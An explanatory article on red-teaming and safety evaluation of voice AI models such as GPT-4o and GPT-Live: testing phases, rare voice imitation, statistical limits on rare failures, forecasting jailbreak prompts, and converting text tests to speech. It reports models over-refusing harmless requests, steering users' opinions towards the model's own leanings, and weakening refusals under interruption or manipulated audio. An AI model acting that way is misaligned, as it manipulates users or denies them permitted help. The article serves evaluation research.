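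A more recent experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), did use speech, and found an effect that nobody had asked the model to produce. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked for about ten minutes to GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to defend one side, defend the other or take no particular position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

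When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. Arguing the opposite moved them 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which Frantzi and colleagues attribute to its built-in leanings. It also argued more thoroughly for the side it seemed to favour. When people disagreed with the model, it addressed their reasons in 83 percent of conversations when defending feminism and in 25 percent when criticising feminism.

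The voice may have had nothing to do with these shifts. GPT-4o wrote the replies and separate software read them aloud, so the model didn't control its own tone. The experiment also had no text group for comparison, and it covered only one model and one topic. A smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), tested both speech and text and found that AI arguments changed opinions in each. Its audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript during the conversation. Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence comparing voice with text sparse, so the red teamers' worry that an emphatic voice makes falsehoods more convincing remains largely untested.

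Asking users would be a poor way to find out whether a voice assistant has influenced them. Participants in the feminism experiment rated the model as about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although the actual shifts in their views differed by more than a factor of two. They found it more persuasive when it flattered or accommodated them, but this behaviour had no detectable connection with whether they changed their minds.

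## Red teaming, and why rare behaviours escape it

OpenAI discovered that GPT-4o could speak in its users' voices when people talked to the model before release and heard it happen. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this discovery as its example of a new risk that human testers can uncover. Its authors are describing their own company's work, so the paper is a good guide to OpenAI's methods but not an independent judgement of them.

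### Four phases of testing GPT-4o

External testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and from fields including child safety, law and linguistics. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to get past the safeguards the company was developing.

| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
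| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | One turn |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One or several turns |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several turns |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Several turns in real time |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some of the "more than 100" testers probably took part in more than one. The model also changed between phases, from early development versions to final release candidates.

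In the first phase, a tester sent one message and received one reply. That is enough to reveal a foreign accent or an offensive guess about the speaker. It could even reveal an imitation of the user, since the model has already received the user's voice. But a single exchange can't show whether the model gives in when a user persists after a refusal, or whether its voice changes over several minutes. Testers could only find those failures once OpenAI allowed longer conversations in the second phase. That phase also added images, so a tester could, for example, hold up a photograph of a stranger and ask aloud who it was. The third phase added generated images.

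Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases. In the fourth, they used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, as customers later would, often with background noise. They could now talk over the model, cough while it was listening or let its voice echo from the phone's loudspeaker back into the microphone. OpenAI's evidence that interruptions weakened the model's safety training most likely comes from this phase, because it is the only one the company describes as taking place in real time.

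OpenAI doesn't say in which phase a tester first heard the imitation. If it was the first phase, ten people sending single messages were enough to find it. But if it was the fourth, a developer who tests only through an internal tool could easily release a model with the same fault.

### From one discovery to a repeatable test

OpenAI tells testers to record what they said, what the model answered, the kind of problem they found and how serious it seemed. Staff then decide whether one of the company's existing rules covers the case. If none does, they have to write a new rule or decide how the model should behave.

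Voice imitation didn't fit neatly into the existing rules. It is related to fraud and impersonation, but a user who hears the assistant speak in their voice hasn't been defrauded. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI also treated it as a question of user experience, and wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voice. This made the problem much easier to measure, because any departure from that voice counts as a failure, whether or not it is harmful.

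One recorded incident is not enough for a test, so the team has to produce more examples like it. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts like those red teamers had written. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each prohibited request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. For GPT-4o, the company sometimes used testers' findings to generate artificial data on a specific problem, and it reused their recordings to check whether safeguards worked for a variety of voices. Software or human reviewers then graded the replies.

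The test for wrong voices let OpenAI evaluate its voice training and its classifier. The company can also repeat such a test on every new version with little effort, whereas a new round of human testing takes months.

Speech makes several of these steps harder. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so a cough that once led to an imitation may not cause one again. Engineers would have to replay the same recording many times to learn whether the cough mattered. If the problem began with an interruption, they would also need its exact timing, which a list of prompts and replies doesn't record. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers' documentation will have to change as conversations become longer and involve more modalities.

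A repeatable test also detects only the failure it was designed to find. OpenAI later created a "hallucination-with-noise" test for a transcription model, using recordings of real background noise. The company says it had optimised the model for short utterances and noisy surroundings, conditions much like those it had linked to voice imitation in 2024. The test should catch a transcription model that invents words when there is traffic noise, but it wouldn't reveal that a speech-to-speech model had started to hum.

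### What outside organisations tested

Two independent organisations also assessed GPT-4o. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave the model 86 tasks in virtual computer environments, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might deceive their developers, used 14 tasks to test how well the model could reason about itself and about the beliefs of others.

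Neither assessment covered the voice. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo after releasing GPT-4o with text output only, and says their work focused on text and vision. That focus was reasonable for the risks they were examining, since a model can break into a computer without using speech. But the system card reports no comparable outside assessment of the voice.

The red teamers came from outside OpenAI too, but the company selected and instructed them and decided which version they could use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, which is probably true compared with using employees alone. They also say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways of holding a developer accountable for the risks discovered. An independent laboratory with access to the voice model could have published how many conversations it held and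 how many imitations it heard, figures that OpenAI left out when it reported "rare instances".

### GPT-Live and Google's voice models

OpenAI tested GPT-Live in three rounds, with red teamers from inside and outside the company. They began before the model had received any safety training and repeated the exercise twice as OpenAI improved it. They looked at eight subjects:

- voices that sound like a child's
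- impersonation
- identifying speakers
- guessing sensitive traits
- self-harm
- emotional reliance
- scams and manipulation
- disturbances in the audio

All three rounds took place without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. This made the model's own faults easier to find, because a classifier can end a conversation before the tester hears what the model was about to say. But the testers weren't using the product that customers received, so they couldn't discover, for example, whether a classifier reacted too late or kept disconnecting people with a certain accent. OpenAI's claim that the later rounds confirmed its remedies were robust can therefore apply only to the remedies built into the model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing the type of access to suit the question, so a fourth round with all the safeguards switched on would have been sensible.

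The GPT-Live card gives less detail about testing than its predecessor did. It doesn't give the number of testers, languages or conversations, and it mentions no outside organisation comparable to METR. OpenAI gave at least one outside user, the software developer Simon Willison, access to GPT-Live in the iPhone app for a few weeks before launch. Previews like this can reveal problems in ordinary use, but the card doesn't mention any previews.

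Google publishes even less about its testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is the official description of a model that takes in sound, images, video and text, and can answer in speech. It mentions red teaming, reviews by specialist teams and evaluations during and after training, but gives no phases, numbers or findings about the voice. All six kinds of prohibited content it lists, such as hate speech and dangerous medical advice, could occur in writing. Two outside companies, Artificial Analysis and Scale AI, ran audio tests on the model, but these measured abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

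To assess Flash Live for the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relies on its evaluation of a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model didn't reach the company's danger thresholds, so the company concludes that Flash Live is unlikely to reach them either. This reasoning works for risks that increase with general ability, such as help with a cyberattack, but it wouldn't work for voice imitation, because a model can be poor at reasoning and still copy a voice very well. In 2022, Google's AudioLM continued speech in strangers' voices even though it couldn't hold a conversation.

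On its page about live dialogue, Google DeepMind adds that internal and external evaluations took place, again without details. But the company has disclosed some faults. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), its live translator may change voice after a long pause, or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Background noise can also cause unwanted sounds in some translations. Google DeepMind doesn't say how often these faults occur, but a business planning to use the translator at least knows to test it with long pauses and several speakers.

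### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations and never encounter a certain behaviour. Its true rate could still be above zero, and the reasoning that applied to the voice classifier's perfect recall gives an upper limit. If *p* is the chance that the behaviour occurs in one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the limit is the value of *p* at which *n* clean conversations in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

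(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. This figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

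If testers don't see a behaviour in 30,000 conversations, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, it could occur 1,000 times in 10 million public conversations. ChatGPT has so many voice users that they might hold that many conversations in days.

To reach even 30,000 conversations, each of the 65 people in the last phase of OpenAI's testing would have had to hold about 460. To bring the limit down to one in a million, which is ten cases in 10 million conversations, each would need to hold about 46,000. At five minutes per conversation, that would take each person almost two years of 40-hour weeks. OpenAI doesn't publish how many conversations its testers held.

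The calculation also assumes that testers notice every case. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or 1 in 5,000 after 30,000 apparently clean conversations. Testers could easily miss a half-second change of voice in a long answer, especially if they were concentrating on whether the answer was dangerous.

Adding up the conversations from several phases would make the test look larger than it was, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o. A conversation without unexpected behaviour in the March version is weak evidence about the version OpenAI released. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from one round of red teaming may no longer apply after an update. A behaviour absent in March could appear in June, perhaps because of training that fixed a different problem.

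Finding a few cases doesn't give a precise rate either. If testers heard three imitations in 30,000 conversations, the best estimate would be 1 in 10,000, but the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. After attempting a fix, the developer would need another 30,000 conversations with no imitations to show that the rate was now probably below 1 in 10,000. A repeatable test helps because software can replay difficult recordings far more often than people can.

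### Why testers' conversations are different

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs in the kind of conversation that testers had. To apply that limit to public use, the developer would need a random sample of ordinary use, which red teamers don't provide.

Suppose a model imitates the user in 1 percent of conversations held in a moving car and nowhere else. Suppose also that 1 percent of all conversations take place in moving cars. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. Testers who work only at desks won't find the problem even after a million conversations. But if one tester holds 300 conversations in a moving car, the chance of hearing at least one imitation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Those 300 conversations are as useful for finding this fault as 30,000 chosen at random.

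Red teamers can therefore find rare behaviour much faster than the rule of three suggests, if they test the conditions that trigger it. Part of their job is to try strange things, and a tester who mumbles, sings or leaves the phone next to a radio may create conditions that ordinary users rarely do. But a developer can't use the results to calculate how often customers will meet the problem. A tester might record three imitations in a day of deliberate coughing, while customers would encounter almost none in normal use.

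Testers' expertise can also lead them away from a fault. Before a campaign, OpenAI lists the areas it considers most important, based partly on known problems and expected uses. A tester checking whether a model will help with a crime has to make an understandable request and wait for the answer. That tester would consider a cough and half a word a failed attempt, but OpenAI later linked this sort of message to voice imitation. Ahmad and colleagues describe a partial solution. When the aim is to find new risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them use the model however they like.

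A red team can be less varied than it sounds. A little over 100 people covered 45 languages, so many languages could have had only one or two testers, even though some people speak several. One person's conversations also tend to share a voice, a phone and a room, so they aren't independent in the way the rule of three requires. OpenAI would learn less about the model's behaviour in Korean from a hundred conversations with one speaker than from one conversation each with a hundred speakers.

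### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Their method starts with what they call a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt. A prompt that produces a refusal on the first attempt may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers can measure this by generating many answers to the same prompt, or sometimes by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

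Most of the risk usually comes from a small number of unusually effective prompts, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many kinds of data the highest score will grow by about the same amount each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The researchers draw a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

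The table shows an invented example, in which a developer has tested 1,000 prompts. The first two rows come from the test and the last two from the straight line.

| Number of prompts | Typical highest probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.41 |

No prompt in the test is likely to cause a failure on any single attempt. But a set of 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts, often enough for a determined user to exploit.

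Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance so they could compare a forecast from a small sample with the result from a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72 percent. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

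For most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This is quick but misses other ways of giving the same information. In another experiment, they generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5, although they tested fewer substances and only one model.

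The paper's experiments all used text, so they don't show how well the method would work for speech. Voice imitation resembles the smaller experiment, because a model can copy someone's voice while saying anything. A developer could collect 1,000 recordings of users, including coughs and unfinished sentences, and generate 100 replies to each. If each reply lasted ten seconds, this would produce about 278 hours of speech, which speaker-verification software could compare with the users' voices.

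If the software wrongly reported a match for 1 percent of normal replies, every recording would seem to have an elicitation probability of about 1 percent, which would hide the real differences. People would therefore have to listen to the flagged replies. This is manageable, because there would be about 1,000 of them, lasting less than three hours in total. A bigger difficulty is that 100 replies per recording may not be enough. If even the riskiest recording leads to an imitation only once in 10,000 attempts, all the measured probabilities could be zero, and there would be no line to extend.

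The forecast also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the ones in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't examine what happens when they don't. A test set without recordings from cars, for example, would still miss a fault that occurs only in cars. The researchers suggest making the test more realistic by using earlier users' prompts or prompts from a small trial. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, so that a developer could notice the risk increasing before the behaviour becomes common.

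### Strange sounds after release

ChatGPT users still encountered odd behaviour after OpenAI's tests. OpenAI warned in the 7 June 2025 entry of its *Model Release Notes* that "rare hallucinations in Voice Mode persist" after an update to Advanced Voice Mode. These were sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The update could also cause unexpected changes in tone and pitch, more noticeable with some voices than others.

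The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who reported hearing an advertisement during a conversation, although OpenAI didn't run advertisements at the time. The model most likely generated it. Many recordings of people talking come from programmes with music and commercial breaks, so a model that has learned to continue recordings may occasionally produce music or advertisements too.

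A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum fits this explanation. In the thread *Random Music/SFX Realtime Model*, a developer called Srmuhs reported that gpt-realtime, the version of the voice model that OpenAI released to outside developers in August 2025, occasionally produced music and sound effects. Instructions to the model hadn't solved the problem. Someone who seems to work at OpenAI replied that the company had removed data with background music from the later stages of training, and suggested a smaller model from December 2025. The thread doesn't show whether this worked, but OpenAI evidently suspected the training data, which written instructions can't change.

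Red teaming hadn't entirely missed this kind of fault. OpenAI's 2024 system card already listed background noises and sound effects among the sounds that a transcript of the model's speech might not show, and OpenAI had built filters to block music. The company doesn't explain why music-like sounds still reached users a year later. The filters may have been looking for recognisable songs, or OpenAI may have relaxed them. Rare faults are also hard to fix once known, because engineers can't easily reproduce them or confirm that they have gone.

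Reports continued in 2026 but are difficult to verify. *Texas Woman Uses ChatGPT. Then She Hears Background Noise* (Bjella, 2026) describes a woman's claim that ChatGPT attributed noises during a conversation to "other people" who couldn't hear her. The story appeared on BroBible, an entertainment site, and relies on her account. Even if her account is accurate, the model's explanation isn't evidence of where the noises came from, because a language model asked about a sound will usually produce a plausible answer and may have no record of making the sound itself.

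OpenAI's 2025 notes don't list imitation of the user among the remaining problems. That would be expected if the voice classifier was working, but it is weak evidence, because a user whose conversation suddenly ends would probably blame the internet connection. None of these sources includes the number of conversations without a strange sound, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

### Releasing a voice in stages

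A developer can use the first stage of a release as a further test. OpenAI planned to give GPT-4o's new voice to a small group of paying users in late June 2024, but postponed this by a month. In the announcement, which OODA Loop quotes, the company said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content" and preparing its systems for millions of users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays full rollout of ChatGPT's new voice mode until fall*, all ChatGPT Plus subscribers were to have access by the autumn if the voice met OpenAI's standards for safety and reliability.

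If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a full release with 10 million conversations produces about 1,000 cases, and a first stage with 1 percent of those conversations produces about ten. A developer that notices those ten and fixes the cause prevents the other 990.

Noticing them is the difficult part. If only one affected user in 100 reports what happened, the developer has less than a 10 percent chance of receiving any report from those ten cases. A small release therefore needs automatic monitoring as well. To find cases of a wrong voice, the developer could review every alarm from its classifier, but someone would have to listen to private conversations, most of which contain no imitation. OpenAI can use at least some recordings for this work, from people who agreed to share their audio to improve its models. It built part of the GPT-Live evaluation from recordings of conversations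 with the previous voice mode.

The first users may not be typical, because people who pay for early access to a new voice probably have newer phones and more experience with chatbots than the average user. Selecting users at random would give a better estimate. It would also be fairer to people whose country or language would otherwise get the product only after it had been tested on others.

GPT-Live reached the public much faster than GPT-4o's voice. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT Live* reports that the worldwide release began on the day of the announcement, with GPT-Live as the default voice model and a smaller version for free users. Outside developers got access later. OpenAI's two years of experience with voice conversations may justify the faster release, but that experience is least useful for finding faults that come from the full-duplex design, which was new to ChatGPT.

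Users who dislike GPT-Live can return to an older mode until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI retires both Standard and Advanced Voice, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. Standard Voice is a cascaded system and can't copy the user's voice. If someone finds a serious fault in GPT-Live after that date, OpenAI will no longer have this simpler system running to replace it.

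One user quoted by TechRadar complained of paying a subscription to "beta-test" OpenAI's decisions. The complaint was about losing a familiar voice mode, but it also applies to staged releases. Ahmad and colleagues say red teamers should receive fair pay, give informed consent and have access to mental health support, because the work can expose them to disturbing material. Early customers may hear the same material without any of these protections. That is a minor imposition when the fault is an unexpected burst of music, but harder to defend when the fault might encourage someone to harm themselves. Developers should use trained testers to look for faults that serious before any customer has access. For less serious faults, OpenAI could ask a random sample of users for permission, tell them what to listen for and give them a button to report it.

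## Turning written safety tests into spoken ones

When a text model gains speech, its developer needs to know whether it still refuses the requests it refused in writing. Red teaming is a slow way to check this if the developer already has text-based tests for it. OpenAI had such tests before it built GPT-4o, so it used software to read them aloud.

### From a typed request to a scored answer

The conversion has five steps:

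1. Testers take a prompt from a written test, such as a request for help with a crime.

2. TTS software turns the prompt into a recording. OpenAI used Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

3. GPT-4o receives the recording and answers in speech.

4. Testers produce a transcript of the answer.

5. The rule-based classifier from the written test scores the transcript.

OpenAI could therefore keep its prompts and scoring tools and compare spoken results directly with typed ones. It converted tests of knowledge and ability in the same way.

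Some written tests don't work aloud. Equations and code are awkward to read out, and text-to-speech loses information when a prompt relies on symbols or spacing. OpenAI left out or rewrote such prompts because it thought people were unlikely to say them in a voice conversation. From MMLU, a large exam covering many academic subjects, it kept 12 subjects without much mathematical or scientific notation.

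OpenAI also warns that an apparent mistake by the model may be a mistake by the TTS software. In a safety test, such a mistake can make the model look safer than it is. If the software mispronounces the name of a poison, GPT-4o may misunderstand the request and talk about something harmless, and the classifier will count the answer as safe. Suppose 7 percent of all answers are unsafe, but the model failed to understand one harmful request in ten. Among the requests it understood, the unsafe share is 7/90, or 7.8 percent. Testers could reduce this error by transcribing each recording before the test and discarding those that no longer match the original prompt.

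### How much safe behaviour carried over

OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-4o in each modality:

| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refusing | 0.81 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o wrongly refused nearly one in five harmless requests in both modalities, so it didn't stay safe in speech simply by refusing more.

OpenAI calls this strong transfer from text to audio, though the unsafe share rose from 5 to 7 percent, an increase of two fifths. Because the published scores are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. The difference could also be due to chance. If the two scores came from independent samples, each sample would need about 1,080 prompts for a difference this small to be statistically significant, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used.

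The averages also don't show how often the model handled the same request differently. Safety transfer can be defined as the share of prompts answered safely in text that the model also answers safely in speech:

*T* = P(safe in both) / P(safe in text).

Of 100 prompts, GPT-4o answered 95 safely in text and 93 in speech. If every prompt that failed in text also failed in speech, 93 were safe in both, and *T* is 93/95, or about 98 percent. If none of the failures overlapped, only 88 were safe in both, and *T* is about 93 percent. In that case, GPT-4o handled seven requests safely in text but not in speech, and the reverse was true for five others. A developer would want to look at those seven because they might have something in common, such as a technical term that sounds like an everyday word.

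Refusals could plausibly transfer between text and speech in a model like GPT-4o because one network processes both. If a typed request and its spoken version lead to similar internal states, a model trained to refuse one should also refuse the other. Moshi predicts a piece of text for its own speech before the corresponding sound, so a refusal learned in writing might also influence the spoken answer through that text. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4o has anything similar.

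The same typed sentence can be spoken in countless ways, with different voices, speeds, hesitations and rooms. Training on typed requests teaches the model little about these differences. A recording unlike anything in the training data might produce an internal state similar enough to the one produced by the typed request for the model to understand it, but not similar enough to trigger a refusal. This would explain why refusals learned from text can seem to carry over almost completely to clean recordings but still fail on others, although nobody has shown that this happened in GPT-4o.

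Converted tests also include only requests that could be typed. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused harmless tasks that have no natural written equivalent, such as counting the speakers in a recording. A developer could therefore get almost the same over-refusal score in text and audio without noticing that the voice version refuses reasonable questions about sound.

Even if a model's refusals carry over from writing to speech, its other behaviour may not. GPT-4o beat its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on 21 of 22 written tests of medical knowledge, but OpenAI says further work is needed to find out whether those results carry over to speech.

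### Accents and tone of voice

One advantage of TTS over human volunteers is that it can repeat exactly the same words in many voices. OpenAI used this to test whether GPT-4o treated people with different accents equally. Voice Engine read the prompts in three of the company's preset voices and in 27 other English voices, copied from samples of speakers from many countries.

On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices than with the preset ones. Overall, its refusals didn't vary with the voice. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how faithfully Voice Engine, which generated the accents, reproduced them. If it softened a strong accent, the recording would have been easier for GPT-4o to understand than the real speaker. The testing also covered only English.

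Tone is harder to include. Suppose a written test of how a model responds to distress contains the sentence "I'm fine, I just want to sleep." Text-to-speech software will probably read this in an even voice. A person might say it while crying, which would call for a different answer. The written test doesn't include that answer, because its author never had to decide how the sentence sounded. Someone would have to write new instructions for how to say the sentence and new rules for scoring the response.

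The transcript of the answer similarly omits tone, so the classifier receives the same four words whether "That sounds really hard" is sympathetic or sarcastic. It also omits music, sound effects and any sign that the model used the wrong voice.

Written prompts also have one author, whereas in a car or a kitchen several people may talk at once, and the model has to decide whose request to answer. If a parent asks for a horror story and a child in the background asks for more blood, the model has to recognise that a child is listening to answer safely. OpenAI lists cross-talk, intonation and background noise among the conditions that a text-to-speech test may not capture.

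### Noise, echoes and interruptions

Those missing conditions seem to matter for safety. OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the audio was poor or when it was interrupted, whether deliberately or accidentally. The company's safeguards against this were new or still in development.

The evidence is described as "anecdotal", so there is no rate to compare with the 0.93. But that score comes from recordings of software reading text aloud without interruption, so it is probably too optimistic for a phone on a busy street. The size of the error is unknown and could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

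An interruption could weaken a refusal even when the audio is clear. If the user cuts in after "I'm sorry, but I can't", the conversation contains half a refusal followed by a new request. A model trained on complete exchanges has seen few examples of this, and may respond as if the refusal weren't final. OpenAI doesn't offer an explanation, so this is a guess.

Noise, at least, would be easy to add to a converted test. Engineers can mix a recording with traffic or chatter at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, which they express in decibels:

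SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. Testers could separate the effect of speech from the effect of noise by running the same prompts as text, as clean recordings and as recordings with several levels of noise. Testing 1,000 prompts in 27 voices and four sound conditions would take 108,000 exchanges. At 20 seconds each, these would produce 600 hours of audio, a lot for human testers but manageable for software running many conversations at once.

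Interruptions take more work because the model's answer differs each time, and the interrupting voice has to start at a particular moment in it. A second voice model could play the user, as GPT-Live-1 did in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments on long conversations. Testers would then have to check that the simulated user interrupted at realistic moments.

People can also manipulate audio to get past a model's refusals, and a good score on ordinary speech is weak evidence that the model will resist such attacks.

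### Two test sets for GPT-Live

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built new tests around the ways people use voice models. One set starts from recordings of users who had agreed to share audio of their conversations with Advanced Voice Mode, GPT-Live's predecessor. OpenAI checked their permission, removed ineligible recordings and took steps to reduce personal information before using the others.

The other set is synthetic. OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, aiming at difficult cases and the limits of what the model may say, then converted them into speech. The method derives from the one used for GPT-4o, but uses prompts written for the purpose.

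The table shows how Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live scored on each set, where 1.00 is perfect. "Mini" refers to the smaller version of each system.

| Category | Users' recordings | Users' recordings, mini | Synthetic speech | Synthetic speech, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
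| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

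Results on illicit behaviour improved greatly in both sets and for both model sizes. On users' recordings, the larger model's share of bad answers fell from 26 to 3 percent.

Real recordings should solve several problems with TTS, since they contain actual hesitations, accents and noise, but only if the model hears them. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and then evaluating that response. GPT-Live may have heard the recording, with the transcript used only for scoring, but the literal order of the steps suggests that it may have answered the transcript. In that case, the test would contain real users' words without the sound of their speech, and would reveal less about noisy audio than the synthetic set, for which OpenAI explicitly says the model received speech.

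### Why the two sets disagree

For the larger model, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on users' recordings but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic speech. OpenAI says the two sets test different risks. Its synthetic prompts present clear problems, including rare ones. Real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history and may include repeated attempts to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. The company says failures in these conversations can be subtler and less severe but still matter.

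In a test of emotional reliance, a synthetic user might say outright that they no longer need any friends apart from the assistant, and the model can recognise the problem from that sentence. A real user may just say good night to the assistant every evening. No single message is worrying, so the model has to judge the whole conversation, as do researchers who study attachment to chatbots.

The synthetic set may also resemble GPT-Live's training. OpenAI wrote the set's prompts from the same kind of policies that it presumably uses to teach its models safe behaviour. A model could learn to recognise problems as the policies describe them but miss them in ordinary speech. OpenAI cautions that strong results on the set may not carry over to real use.

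Another possible reason is that GPT-Live can pass a question to a more capable text model, and OpenAI ran these tests with that function switched on. A request for instructions to do something illegal may well go to the text model, whose own safety training doesn't have to carry over from text to speech. Small talk with a lonely person is more likely to stay with the voice model. If so, part of the improvement on illicit behaviour comes from the text model. OpenAI could check this by repeating the test with the function switched off, but its card gives no such scores.

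OpenAI says the decline on users' recordings is not statistically significant, which means only that chance could plausibly explain it. The card doesn't give the size of the set, but it was probably under about 270 conversations per model, because a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would be significant at that size if the comparison treated the two models' results as independent samples. With 200, the usual 95 percent interval would run from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of one, which is too wide to show that the new model is as good as the old one.

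### What a test built from old failures measures

Across the six categories that appear in both sets, the larger GPT-Live model averaged 0.93 on users' recordings and 0.94 on synthetic speech. Advanced Voice Mode, the older model, averaged 0.89 and 0.72. The improvement was much bigger on synthetic speech almost entirely because the older model scored lower there. OpenAI aimed the synthetic set especially at the areas where it thought its existing models were weakest.

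It also built the set of users' recordings around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal answers. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model has fixed known problems, but it favours the new model in a comparison.

Suppose an old and a new model each handle 9,500 out of 10,000 conversations well. Both fail on the same 100 conversations, and each also fails on 400 that the other handles well. On a test made from the old model's 500 failures, the old model scores zero. The new model fails only on the 100 shared failures and scores 80 percent, although the two are equally good in ordinary use. If the developer had built the test from the new model's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

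OpenAI's sets are much less extreme than this, since Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.96 on some recordings. A model's answers are partly random, so a conversation that went badly once may go well when testers repeat it. OpenAI also used the latest version of the old model, which may have improved after the recordings were made, and an answer can be less than ideal without being unsafe. Repeating the test removes failures that were bad luck, but those caused by weaknesses peculiar to the old model remain and continue to favour its successor.

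Advanced Voice Mode took turns with the user, so its failures also can't include mistakes that only a full-duplex model like GPT-Live makes, such as murmuring agreement while somebody describes a plan to hurt themselves. OpenAI would have to look for those separately, perhaps in recordings of GPT-Live.

The scores also don't show how often users receive a bad answer. OpenAI says they are "not prevalence weighted", meaning the mix of conversations doesn't match everyday use. GPT-Live-1 failed on 4 percent of the users' recordings about self-harm. That rate would produce 40 bad answers per million conversations if one conversation in 1,000 were as difficult as these, but fewer than one if only one in 100,000 were. Failures in easier conversations would add to either figure.

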